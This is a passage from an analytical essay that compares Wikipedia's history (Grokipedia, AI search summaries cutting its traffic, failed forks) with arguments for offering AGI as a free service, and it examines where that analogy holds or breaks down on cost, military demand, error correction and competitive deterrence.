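DiResta and Robertson also found that Grokipedia had apparently stopped changing. A sample of 34,519 pages with suggested edits showed no decisions after 24 April, and archived copies of about 480 other pages showed no changes to the text. As of 5 August, they did not know whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project. Grokipedia did have devoted contributors, and 13 people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions. But contributors could only send requests to xAI's system, so they could not keep the encyclopedia current once that system stopped responding.

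Money and a language model had been enough to produce an encyclopedia, but not a reliable one. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (November 2026), Adair still credited Grokipedia with finding obscure facts that Wikipedia lacked.

### Answers without an encyclopedia

Wikipedia has lost far more visits to AI products that answer questions directly. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the ordinary search results. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) measured the effect on Wikipedia by comparing articles in different languages. Most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe, where Google did not introduce the feature by default until 2025.

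Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024, and made a similar comparison with French. After AI Overviews appeared, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month, which is roughly fifteen times Grokipedia's total traffic in June 2026.

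Only about 40% of the English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by roughly 12% to 14%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of traffic. The data also end in 2024, so the effect may now be larger. Even so, a loss of 1.2 billion visits a year is small compared with the more than 130 billion page views Wikipedia receives annually in all languages.

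Chatbots may have reduced readership too. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Lyu and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, popular new articles that resembled its output lost more readers than others. The evidence that people also edited these articles less was weaker. Losing editors would be the greater danger, because the process that defeated Wikipedia's copies could then work against Wikipedia. In the earlier example, an encyclopedia with 100 million readers would have too few editors once it lost more than half its readers.

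Wikipedia helped to create some of the competitors that now draw its readers away. Its free licence lets AI developers train on its articles, and Prospect reports that virtually all large language models depend heavily on them. Without those articles, these competitors could hardly have answered so many questions.

### How AGI differs from an encyclopedia

Another reader costs Wikipedia almost nothing. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it, spends about $200 million a year, or 0.15 cents per page view, including salaries. At mid-2026 prices, a page-long answer from a cheap open-weight model cost even less. But a person can read only so many pages a day, while one user might want an AGI to work on a thousand tasks around the clock. This difference weakens the analogy between Wikipedia and a free AGI service, but less so for published weights, which users would run at their own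 expense.

The analogy with Wikipedia is stronger if a rival must start from scratch, because competing at the frontier of AI takes billions of dollars and few investors would spend that much to challenge a free product. It is weaker if the rival can copy an existing AGI. Wikipedia's forks failed because they had the articles but too few editors, whereas a copied AGI could itself write code, do research and perhaps improve its own design without volunteers.

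A slight advantage is almost worthless in an encyclopedia but can be very valuable in an AGI, which weakens the analogy with Wikipedia. A reader loses nothing when somebody else has a more accurate encyclopedia, but a trading firm may lose nearly every bargain to a rival whose AGI finds it a second earlier. Such firms would pay a great deal for a slightly faster AGI.

**Military use.** A better encyclopedia doesn't help an army win battles, but governments have still wanted their own. The Great Soviet Encyclopedia, first published in 1926, was meant to show the superiority of socialist culture. Its successor has supplied material for Ruwiki, a pro-Russian fork of Wikipedia. A state that rejects a free encyclopedia for political reasons has a far stronger reason to build its own AGI if its enemies can use a free one. The analogy between Wikipedia and AGI is weakest here, because such a state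 doesn't need customers for its AGI.

A free AGI might still discourage investors, but the Wikipedia analogy is weaker as an argument for safety. A misleading fork of Wikipedia harms mainly the people who believe it, whereas one reckless group with a copy of an AGI could harm everyone. *Should AI Be Open?* warns that publishing AI designs lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI is developed.

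**Correcting errors.** A reader who finds a mistake in Wikipedia can usually fix it, and anyone who disagrees can see the change and dispute it in public. The correction reaches almost all readers because they use the same live copy. The analogy is also weaker here because nobody can find and rewrite a faulty sentence in a language model, and a corrected version of published weights would not replace the copies already in use.

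### The entrants that a free project deters

Wikipedia made it pointless to offer a similar general encyclopedia, even for a company as rich as Google. It did not deter Musk, who wanted to change what people read, or the AI companies, which offered answers instead of articles. A free AGI would face similar challenges from governments that want power more than sales and from developers with a new and more capable kind of system. These challengers are among the most dangerous competitors, so a free AGI might keep out only the cautious imitators.

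Generalising from one exceptional success is also risky. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there still a role for collaborative, open-source efforts like Wikipedia?*, Wikipedia is the only non-commercial site among the 50 most visited. Firefox, one of the examples in the 2012 proposal, was also free and open, but Google launched its own free browser, Chrome, in 2008, and by one widely used count Chrome had overtaken Firefox before the end of 2011. Google could afford to give Chrome away because it earned its money from advertising. A company with another source of income could enter the market for AGI in the same way.

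The fate of encyclopedias is no evidence that less competition makes a dangerous technology safer, because no catastrophe would have followed if Encarta had stayed open or Citizendium had thrived. Wikipedia's history does illustrate the risk of relying on a single project. In 2013 MIT Technology Review observed that many online services depended on Wikipedia because there was no other free source like it. Google and Apple's Siri repeated its contents as fact, yet the site had changed little in a decade and, in the magazine's view, was in trouble. An error in Wikipedia could therefore spread to people who had never visited it, just as a flaw in the only AGI could reach every service built on it.
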